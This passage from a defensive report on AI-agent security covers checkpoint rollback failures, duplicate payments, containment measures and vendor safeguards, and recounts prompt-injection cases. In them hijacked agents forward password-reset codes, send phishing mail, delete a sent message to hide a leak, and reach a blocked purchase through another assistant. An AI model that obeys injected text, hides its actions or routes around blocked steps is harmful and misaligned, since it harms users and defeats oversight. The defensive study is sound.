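The double payment violates a property that *Safe to Resume?*, by Wu and colleagues, calls "execution continuity". This property requires that, after a recovery, everything the agent relies on for security, such as approvals, test results and its record of past actions, fits together as it would in a run without a rollback. Sometimes the restored state could never have existed in such a run, such as a passed virus scan for a file that is infected again. In other cases the restored state is plausible but permits something an uninterrupted run would not, such as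 two payments under one approval.

They identify five ways in which recovery breaks continuity. The examples in the table apply them to the furniture maker.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's internal state | The agent remembers checking a price list, but the file outside the checkpoint has gone back to an unchecked version |
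| Inconsistent checkpoint | The checkpoint combines parts from different moments | The saved conversation describes the price list as corrected, but the saved file dates from before the correction |
| Changed outside world | The restored state relies on facts that no longer hold | The agent sends the customer list to someone who left the firm after the checkpoint |
| Different replay | The agent repeats a step with a different result, but an earlier approval or check still counts | The manager approved an order from one supplier, and the agent uses the approval for another |
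| Unrecorded effect | The rollback erases the agent's record of something it did outside | The agent pays the same invoice twice |

A rollback can also leave behind something that nobody tracks. If an agent creates an access key for a cloud service and a rollback erases the record of it, the agent creates another key while the first stays active. Rollbacks can also weaken random checks. An agent that repeats a test on a random sample of a program's functions may draw a different sample and miss a fault it found the first time.

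### Three demonstrations

Wu and colleagues turned three of these failures into working attacks on widely used agent systems. The attacker could only influence something the agent used, such as an outside service, and cause an ordinary failure that led to a recovery. The attacks did not alter any checkpoint or break the rollback feature.

Hermes, a general-purpose agent, removed malware from a software project and passed a security check. A rollback then brought back the infected files but left the passed result in place, and Hermes released the project as verified. Cline, a coding agent, was authorised to set up mail forwarding only on a user's test mailbox. The mail service later switched to the user's real mailbox, and a rollback restored Cline's task but not the mail service, so Cline set up forwarding on the real mailbox. An agent built with LangGraph paid an invoice twice under a single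 approval because the rollback removed its record of the first payment.

### How often recovery fails

To measure how common such failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems (1,735 runs in total). In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and checked for all five failures. The table gives the share of each system's runs in which a failure occurred, calculated from the study's counts.

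| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | Changed outside world | Different replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

E2B avoided both internal failures because it saves a sandbox's files and memory together. Cline lets users restore files and task history separately, and Hermes restores the chosen files but only the most recent turn of the conversation. As a result, both often combined files and history from different moments. The systems save at different times, so the table doesn't rank their security. CrewAI, for example, had no failures caused by external changes because it saved its checkpoints at the start of a task, before the agent had relied on anything external.

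The high figures probably overstate the danger, because Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the affected state could change the task's outcome, whether or not anyone could profit from it. Still, when they picked 30 of the failures and built an attack on each, all 30 attacks worked.

The figures for unrecorded effects are probably too low for an agent that pays invoices and writes e-mails all day, because few of the tested tasks changed anything at an outside service. Most took place on command lines, in databases or in a simulated household, and none of the five systems was tested as a browser agent on live websites.

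Saving a checkpoint before a payment instead of after it, to avoid paying twice, doesn't make recovery safe if the agent is interrupted between the two steps. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and interrupted each one at that point. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the restored agent proceeded as if it had done something it hadn't. In ordinary use, interruptions rarely fall between the two steps.

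Vague wording in the saved state adds to the problem. The researchers found 1,357 phrases such as "now" and "current state", which can mean something different after a restore. A host can reduce this risk with little effort by saving exact dates, account numbers and file versions.

These risks are harder to accept because rollback often doesn't repair failed runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough to repair 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A language model classified the runs, which came from collections of ordinary failures, not attacks. Rollback may do better against prompt injection, because restoring a sufficiently old checkpoint at least removes the attacker's text from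 the conversation.

### Why duplicate detection fails

Many payment services protect customers against accidental repeat payments. Each request carries an identifier, and if the service receives the same identifier twice, it returns the original result without paying again. This works for an ordinary program because it resends the request it saved, but a language model writes the request again from scratch and may give it a new identifier, in which case the service would pay twice.

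*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where the model also makes up the identifier. The agent, Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B, made transfers at a simulated bank that rejected repeated identifiers. After a restore, the agent chose a new identifier and the bank paid a second time in all 10 trials. The bank never paid twice in 10 trials without a restore. Removing the deliberate randomness from the model's output doesn't reliably help, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

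A rollback may also give an agent back a single-use approval it has already used. In both of Zheng and colleagues' trials, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Such a list may not be enough if the host can get a new single-use approval for the same decision by the manager. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend counting how often the agent has acted on each decision, and keeping that count where a rollback can't change it.

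Zheng and colleagues propose a system, also called ACRFence, that records every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the record. It ignores details that naturally change, such as identifiers and times, and compares those that show what the agent intends, such as the amount and the recipient. If the request repeats an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without carrying out the action again. If the request differs, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. ACRFence also warns the agent before it reuses a spent approval.

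In the furniture maker's case, the restored agent would receive the receipt for the 10:20 payment and move on. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but had not yet built the defence, so how well it would work is unknown. They acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be tricked. It might, for instance, treat a second genuine invoice for €1,200 from the same supplier as a repeat and leave it unpaid.

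### A log that the rollback can't reach

The host can compare a new payment with earlier ones without a language model if it knows which invoice each payment belongs to. Before a payment goes out, the host writes the invoice number, amount and recipient to a log, then adds the bank's response when it arrives. The log must be stored outside everything the host restores. If the agent tries to pay the same invoice after a rollback, the host finds the entry and refuses the payment.

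Recording an action adds negligible delay. In Shah and Kathrotia's test software, each record typically took 22 microseconds to make and used about 700 bytes, while a bank payment takes seconds.

The log can't settle what happened if the connection breaks after the host sends the payment but before the bank answers. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe the choices this leaves:

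- If the host sends the payment again, the firm may pay twice.
- If it assumes that the payment went through, the invoice may stay unpaid.
- If it asks for a refund, it may request money that the firm never sent.

Waiting avoids all three mistakes but doesn't finish the task. Databases that work together have procedures for resolving such doubts, but an outside service may offer none, and then the outcome stays unknown to the host. At the furniture maker, the manager could check the bank's transaction list before letting the agent continue.

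### Identifiers fixed before sending

If the bank accepts request identifiers, the host can resend the payment safely. The host has to create the identifier itself, for example from the invoice number, and save it in the log before the first attempt. After a rollback, the host attaches the same identifier whatever the model writes, and the bank returns the original result. This also works when the host doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded, because the resent request either makes the missing payment or confirms the existing one.

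This adds almost no time, but the service has to support it. Trofimov and Novikov looked at 98,291 tools in the official registry of the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's standard labels can state that repeating a call is harmless, but they have no field for a request identifier, a way to look up the outcome or a way to undo the action. A tool can support these things in its own format, but developers then have to learn each tool's format separately. The existing labels were missing from 26% of the tools, and from 47% when the researchers excluded one publisher that supplied almost half of the tools.

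Repeat payments are even harder to prevent with browser agents, because the host can't attach an identifier to a click on a bank's website. The agent can enter the invoice number as the payment reference, and the host can search recent transactions for it before each payment. This helps the firm notice a repeat, but the bank will usually carry out two payments with the same reference.

### Holding actions until someone has checked them

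A host can also delay external actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts the agent's file changes in a temporary copy and its messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox. Before releasing anything, the system checks the task as a whole, including which earlier information each action draws on. If the check fails, it discards both the file changes and the outbox's contents.

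If a rollback happens while the supplier's payment is still in the outbox, the host deletes the entry, the restored agent creates a new one, and the firm pays once. If the payment has already left, the outbox can't recall it. Cordon gives each entry an identifier, and after a crash it won't resend an action that may have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This prevents the host from sending one entry twice, but if a restored agent writes a new entry for the same invoice, the host would still have to compare it with a log of past payments.

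In tests, Cordon stopped all 45 workflows in which an agent did something risky, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files, before any harm occurred. Simple versions of existing defences stopped 14. Cordon's developers designed the workflows themselves, so unfamiliar attacks may be harder to stop. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

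When Cordon asked for approval and always received it, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, an increase of 23%. Those approvals must have come within seconds, whereas a payment would be delayed for an hour if the manager who had to approve it were at lunch.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reduces the waiting by sorting actions. Reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, happen immediately, and the host cancels them if the task fails. E-mails and bank transfers wait until the task is ready to finish. In a test with 1,000 e-mails, Atomix released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. By the rule used earlier for tests with no failures, up to 0.6% of invalid e-mails could still get through. The result also depends on developers labelling each tool correctly, because a bank transfer marked as reversible would go out immediately.

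Atomix helped agents recover from ordinary faults about as well as checkpoints did. When tool calls failed 30% of the time, agents with Atomix finished 17 of 30 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop without leaving unwanted effects. Agents that restored and replayed checkpoints finished 16, while agents using most other methods finished at most two. A well-designed rollback can therefore do considerably more good than harm, at least on these tasks.

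Some work can't wait for a check at the end. An agent negotiating the price of oak has to send an offer before it can learn the supplier's reply, as Trofimov and Novikov note for negotiations in general. A browser agent also has to click before it can see the next page. If the host withholds the final click on a payment, the bank may log the agent out before the manager decides. Scheduling the payment for the next working day is often more practical, because many banks let customers cancel a scheduled payment until it goes out, though the supplier then waits a day for the money.

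The host can't release several held actions at exactly the same moment. If it releases a payment for timber and then fails to send the order, the firm has paid for something it hasn't ordered. To rule that out, both services would have to take part in a common procedure, which ordinary banks and shops don't offer to agents.

### Undoing an action with another action

When an action has taken effect, the host may be able to reverse it with a second action, such as a refund or a cancellation. Software engineers call this compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adds it to existing agent toolkits by keeping a log of the agent's actions, so recovery doesn't depend on the model planning it.

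*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with checkpoints. All requests to an outside service pass through its software. Before a request changes a database, the software saves the old values, and afterwards it records which entries changed. On a rollback, it undoes the changes in reverse order, because later changes often build on earlier ones. If the agent created a supplier's record and then attached an invoice to it, the invoice has to be removed before the record. Once the changes are undone, the software restores the agent's files and programs.

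In a test with 50 database tasks, saving after every request and then rolling back added 3% to the total time. Planarian refuses any request it can't undo. So far it can undo only database changes, so it would refuse the supplier's payment. It is also designed for cases where nobody else is changing the same data. If the firm's bookkeeper corrected an entry after the agent had edited it, restoring the old value could erase the correction.

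Planarian deliberately leaves the agent's conversation as it is, so the agent remembers what it has already tried. That is useful after a mistake, but after a prompt injection the host would also have to clear the conversation.

A version for bank payments could ask the supplier to return the first €1,200 before the restored agent pays again. The firm would end up paying once, but would be €1,200 short until the refund arrived, perhaps for several days. If the first payment was correct, it's simpler to leave it alone and tell the restored agent about it. Refunds are more useful when the payment was wrong, but an attacker who received the money has no reason to return it.

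Others may also have reacted before the rollback. If the furniture maker cancels an order for oak, the supplier may already have cut the planks. Trofimov and Novikov point out that compensation can't undo such reactions, and that the only general protection is to control when an action becomes visible to outsiders.

### Acts that nothing can undo

| Act at the furniture maker | What is still possible afterwards |
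|---|---|
| Changing a customer's address in the firm's database | Restoring the old address, if nobody has changed it since |
| Paying a genuine supplier twice | A refund or a credit towards the next invoice, usually after some days |
| Paying an attacker | A request to the bank, which may come too late |
| Sending an offer with the wrong price | A correction, though the customer may already have accepted |
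| Sending the bank password to an attacker | A new password, which doesn't reverse what the attacker has already done with the old one |
| Sending the customer list to an attacker | Warning the customers |

A leak can't be undone even when the agent's files look untouched. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by whether they can be reversed, and it doesn't treat a restored file as proof that a disclosure has been undone.

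Many ordinary actions on live websites are also irreversible. Shah and Kathrotia note that nobody can roll back a submitted form or a sent message, so some browser agents try to predict the result of a click before making it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent can still make a harmful click.

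## How do the three measures work together in practice?

Some harm can't be undone, so containment has to limit an attack while it is happening. Suppose the furniture maker has replaced its browser extension with a more careful setup. Each task runs in its own microVM with a new browser profile, and somebody logs in only to the services the task needs. The agent can send five e-mails at once and ten more an hour. The host copies the agent's memory every night.

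### One attack from start to finish

At 10:00 the agent is answering the morning's mail, logged in only to the firm's mailbox, when hidden text in a message takes control of it. The text contains instructions to save a note with fake bank details for the timber supplier, forward a password-reset code for the accounting service, pay a fake invoice, and send all 900 customers a link to a fake payment page.

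The agent saves the note, requests the code and forwards it to the attacker at 10:03. The rate limit can't prevent this, because forwarding the code takes only one e-mail. The agent then sends four messages to customers, which empties the reserve. If it tries to send another message every three seconds, twenty are queued a little over a minute later. The host can connect this queue to a circuit breaker, a rule that stops the agent when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Here the breaker pauses the session at about 10:05 and alerts the manager. With the rate limit alone, ten e-mails could have gone out by 10:30.

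The agent couldn't pay the false invoice because nobody had logged in to the bank in this browser, and the microVM blocked its access to the manager's files. But the agent could read the whole mailbox, and the attacker has used the code to log in to the accounting service from another computer, where isolating the agent's session has no effect.

The manager sees the alert at 10:30. The host saves the session's records and discards the conversation, browser profile and microVM. It then restores the previous night's copy of the memory, which removes the false bank details, and quarantines the e-mail so that the next session doesn't read it. The agent is no longer compromised, but the attacker still has access to the firm's accounts.

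From a computer the agent has never used, the manager changes the passwords, logs out all other devices and checks the mailbox for forwarding rules. The attacker is locked out by 10:45 but has had about 40 minutes to copy the accounts, and the firm has to warn four customers.

In this case, revoking the stolen login was more urgent than resetting the agent, because the paused session could do no further harm while an attacker could still use the login. The breaker could also revoke logins automatically where a service allows it, though a false alarm would then lock the firm out of its own accounts.

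Together, the three measures determine the earlier bound on losses, m(B + rt). Rate limits set the reserve B and the refill rate r, and a value cap limits the harm m from one action. A reset ends the time t. Isolation determines how many accounts the total includes. If a mail session can last at most two hours, the agent can send at most 25 e-mails in it, even if nobody notices the attack. Adding the bank login to that session, with a €2,000 payment cap that refills at €1,000 a day, would add a possible loss of about €2,083. The bound no longer holds once a password or login token leaves the session, because the attacker can then act without going through the host.

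### How the measures can undermine one another

Frequent resets can weaken a rate limit if they also reset its counter. Suppose the host stores the e-mail counter in the session and resets the agent every six minutes. Each new session starts with five permits and earns one more before it ends. If the malicious e-mail is still in the inbox and takes over every session, the attacker can send 60 e-mails an hour. Without resets, the limit would be 15 in the first hour and 10 in each hour after that.

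The budget therefore has to carry over after the restart, as it would with a single counter for the whole mailbox. Chen and colleagues' host likewise never refills its reserve for recovery. If the attacker has used up the permits, the manager could release a few more by hand after checking that the reset worked.

Session isolation can make an attack harder to detect. Suppose the agent runs 40 mail sessions a day, and a compromised memory makes it send one phishing email in each session among its normal replies. No session comes near its rate limit and each log looks ordinary, but the attacker reaches all 900 customers in 23 days. A counter for the whole mailbox would show 40 messages a day to unexpected addresses.

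A series of actions can be harmful even if each one looks innocent, which Kim and colleagues describe as a main reason for monitoring a whole system. More detailed logs improve detection, but they take more storage and expose more private data. A shared log can also weaken isolation, because it brings together information from sessions that the host has kept apart. Sessions should be able to add to the log but not read it.

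A firm can't see an attack that hits a thousand other firms once each, but the agent's provider may. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for attacks across all its users and copies the attackers' techniques to improve its defences.

A wipe can destroy the evidence of how the attack happened. If the host discards the microVM before anyone examines it, the manager may not learn which e-mail caused the compromise or what the agent sent. The host should write its log to another machine as the agent works, and copy the session's disk before deleting it. The log can also prevent the duplicate payments that a rollback might cause.

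Existing products don't always keep evidence separate from the state a user might clear. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the help page for the browser agent in Edge, explains that Copilot saves screenshots of its work with the conversation and keeps them for at most 30 days. A user who deletes a suspicious conversation would also delete its screenshots. If a false memory entry caused harm five weeks after the visit that created it, the screenshots of that visit would already be gone.

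A restart can complete an attack. Kim and colleagues describe two 2023 flaws in AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, that let a malicious web page make the agent overwrite its own program or configuration files. AutoGPT ran the altered files the next time it started, which gave the attacker lasting control and, in one case, access to the computer outside the container. Its developers later made the configuration files read-only and blocked the simplest ways of writing outside the permitted folder. A host should restart only from files that the agent can't change.

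Safeguards other than containment measures can conflict too. Kim and colleagues warn that a filter might remove safety instructions from a text before they reach a later check that relies on them. Firms therefore need to test their safeguards together.

### Google's layers for Gemini

Google's account of Gemini's safeguards is the most detailed description of a deployed design. In its example, a user asks why last month's electricity bill was $389. Gemini opens the utility's website in a cloud browser, downloads old bills and writes a short program to analyse them.

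The first safeguard is a microVM that isolates the browser and the program. Filters scan what Gemini reads for injections, and fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses it can open or send information to. Those rules still apply if an injection gets past the filters.

A component called Policy Guardian checks commands and file changes before they take effect. Simple rules let routine operations through quickly, and a language model compares unclear or risky ones with the user's request and the session history. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user or tell Gemini to try a safer approach, so a false alarm doesn't have to end the task.

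Another component, the Action Safety Agent, checks what Gemini does on websites and in connected apps. It compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the exact details of an action before that action changes anything. It asks the user to confirm high-impact actions, even on a site where the user has chosen "Always allow". At the start of a task, it also blocks abusive automation such as bulk messaging and bulk purchasing.

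This block is the closest thing to a rate limit in Google's description, but unlike a token bucket, it depends on recognising a task or action as abusive. Google gives no maximum number of messages or purchases. A counter would be more dependable against an attacker who makes each message look like part of the user's task. Google used planted injections to test the layers together, but doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded.

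The description also includes no automatic reset after a suspected attack. The user can stop the browser at any time and clear saved logins in the settings, but this works only if the user suspects something.

Gemini in Chrome works in the user's own browser, so it lacks the cloud browser's separation. Besides the website limits discussed earlier, Parker describes a second model that can reject any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. This model sees a summary of the proposed action but not the web page's unfiltered text. After repeated rejections, the agent can hand control back to the user, which works much like a circuit breaker.

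### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft offer

The other large providers differ mainly in where the browser runs and whose logins it uses. The table is based on Google's description, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* and Microsoft's help page.

| Agent | Browser | Logins | Main checks on actions | How a user can clear state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
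| Gemini's cloud browser | MicroVM | Separate from the user's browser, can be saved | Confirmation of high-impact actions, block on bulk messages and purchases | Clear saved logins |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Separate cloud computer | Separate, last until they expire | Permission for new sites, confirmation of payments and bookings | Clear cookies for one site or all |
| Claude in Chrome | The user's own | The user's | Automatic check of each action, permission for financial sites | Use a separate profile |
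| Copilot in Edge | The user's own | The user's cookies, but no saved passwords | Supervision for purchases and e-mails, permission for unfamiliar sites | Delete cookies or use a new profile |

None of these descriptions includes a numerical cap on e-mails, payments or other harmful actions, or an automatic reset when the software detects a possible attack. The companies may have limits that they don't publish, since an attacker who knew the exact numbers could stay below them, but customers can't rely on a limit without knowing what it is.

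ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its user logged in for later tasks, which is convenient but means a compromised session can reach accounts that only earlier tasks needed. By default, OpenAI asks the user before the agent opens a new website, which reduces the danger unless the user has already allowed that site.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes an argument close to the one for containment. It compares an agent with a customer-service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the employee, so a fixed rule in the employer's software limits how much the employee can refund. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to an outside party, a check called Safe Url either shows the user what would be sent or blocks it.

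OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a much stricter setting for people with especially sensitive data. It limits ChatGPT to reading saved copies of web pages and makes agent mode and deep research unavailable. This greatly reduces the ways data can leave, but the furniture maker's agent could no longer order timber. The setting also leaves memory unchanged, so a false note stored there would remain.

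Anthropic's browser agent relies less on isolation. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the extension uses the user's existing logins and can now act without asking for approval each time, because a classifier compares each action with the user's request. In Anthropic's current test, no attack got past the combined safeguards with Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% did with Claude Fable 5. These are good results for prevention, but the safeguards don't reduce what a successful attack could reach.

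Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the risk of a failure into its probability and the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have reduced the probability, while the possible damage grows with each new ability and access right. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, highlights one of the post's principles, that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox if the credentials never enter it. Claude's Chrome extension can't follow that principle fully, because the user's browser is already logged in.

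For this reason, Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. It strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts or access work accounts that contain sensitive company data. The furniture maker's original setup went against this advice, because the firm's bank and accounting service were open in the manager's browser.

Microsoft gives similar advice about profiles and banking. Edge also suspends a site's camera and microphone permissions while Copilot is clicking or scrolling there, but those permissions still apply when Copilot only opens the site. An attack like the video call Shapira and colleagues demonstrated on another browser extension might therefore still work if the site joined the call as soon as it opened.

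### What open-source agents lack

Kim and colleagues compared the defences of six open-source agents in their March 2026 survey. The three browser agents (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern) all filtered incoming content, restricted actions and protected credentials, though mostly incompletely. Skyvern, for example, hid one-time login codes from the model by searching for text that looked like a code, but this didn't protect other kinds of credentials.

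None of the three measures tracked how information from an untrusted page influenced the agent's later actions, required the user to approve important actions, or gave the agent its own identity on the services it used. With a short-lived identity for each task, the furniture maker could cancel a compromised session's access without locking out the manager or the agent's other sessions.

The browser agents kept logs for people to read later, but none had software that monitored them for signs of an attack. Throttling or resetting an agent on suspicion depends on somebody noticing the attack, so this gap weakens both measures. The comparison covers versions from around late 2025, and the developers may have added some of these features since.

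### Guidance for people who run agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (2025) for people who build, secure and manage agents. The list extends older security advice to delegated authority, tool use and long-running tasks.

The developer baeseokjae has matched the listed risks with practical controls. The controls for cascading failures are budgets, circuit breakers, retry caps and rollback plans. Those for agents that have gone out of control include runtime detection, revoking access and an emergency stop. This is one developer's interpretation of the list, but it combines the same measures as the furniture maker example.

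An article in SC Media by a practitioner at the security company Sophos goes further and advises firms to assume that attackers will take over the model. It recommends logging every change to an agent's memory as a security event, because a false entry can affect every later session. It also describes the "Agents Rule of Two", by which an agent should do at most two of the following:

- read content from untrusted sources
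- access sensitive systems
- change something in the outside world.

The furniture maker's agent does all of these when it reads an invoice from a stranger, opens the accounts and makes a payment. To follow the rule, the firm could have one session read the e-mail and another make the payment, with only checked fields passing between them. That would protect the bank account better than a reset, but somebody would have to check new account numbers.

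The article recommends keeping the password in a separate program that carries out a fixed set of requests. This setup suits agents with dedicated tools better than browser agents, since a browser has to hold at least a login cookie.

### Would the measures have helped in known cases?

According to SC Media, the best-known attacks on agents are still demonstrations by researchers. But criminals seem to be showing more interest. A Google study cited by SC Media found 32% more malicious injection attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025.

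EchoLeak, a well-known flaw with a 2025 catalogue number, affected an office assistant rather than a browser agent. Course slides from UT Austin describe how a single e-mail made Microsoft Copilot send out files.

In May 2026, the security company LayerX disclosed a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension, often called ClaudeBleed. The flaw let any other extension in the same browser, even one without special permissions, give Claude orders. LayerX made Claude share a private file from Google Drive, copy source code from a private GitHub project, and email an outsider a summary of the user's last five emails. Claude then deleted the sent message, hiding what it had done.

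Anthropic released an update on 6 May that added approval steps, but LayerX could still get around them. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* reports that getting around them took less than three hours. In the original version, the attacker could also supply the user's approval, so asking for confirmation offered no protection.

The attacks Zenity published in August 2026 included several on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned on X, and a planted comment led it to send phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another attack, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas wasn't allowed to click the final purchase button, so it had Amazon's shopping assistant place the order. OpenAI had known about the problem since January. The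 OECD's AI incident monitor lists Zenity's attacks, which affected browser agents from five companies, under *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026).

OpenAI found another attack on Atlas in 2025. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious e-mail made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then trained the model to resist such attacks.

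The judgements in the following table are an analysis based on the reported effects. Nobody repeated these attacks with the measures in place.

| Case | Rate limit | Isolation | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak: files leaked after one e-mail | Little help, unless it capped the amount of data | Yes, if the network allowed only trusted addresses | Too late |
| Claude extension: files shared and e-mails sent | Little help, since each theft took few actions | Yes, with a profile that had no other extensions or sensitive logins | Only if it also removed the hostile extension |
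| Atlas: phishing messages to all WhatsApp contacts | Yes, with a cap on recipients | Yes, because the newsletter needed no WhatsApp login | Could stop only the remaining messages |
| Atlas: order on Amazon | Only with a spending limit on the account or card | Yes, if the browser wasn't logged in to Amazon | Too late |
| Atlas: letter of resignation | No | No, because the task needed the mailbox | Too late |

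Of the three measures, isolation would have helped in the most cases, because the agents could reach accounts or addresses that their tasks didn't need. Atlas already had a logged-out mode, in which OpenAI says the agent uses none of the browser's existing cookies and isn't logged in to any account without the user's approval. A user who chose this mode for the newsletter would probably have avoided the WhatsApp messages.

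The Amazon order shows why it matters where a limit applies. OpenAI had blocked one button, but the attacker found another way to place the order. A spending limit on the payment card would have applied to both routes.

Resets look weak in this comparison partly because researchers tend to demonstrate attacks with an immediate, visible result. The LABScon conference programme describes a less visible part of Zenity's work, in which the attackers persisted for a long time through the agent's memory, Google Drive files and browser history. A reset that cleared the memory and browser profile would remove much of this. The Drive files would remain because they are in the user's online account, and the reset agent could read the attacker's text there again.

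With the resignation letter, the automatic limits had nothing unusual to detect, because the agent sent only one message, to a real colleague. The user would have had to stop it before it was sent, and an outbox that held the e-mail for approval would have worked if the user read the text.
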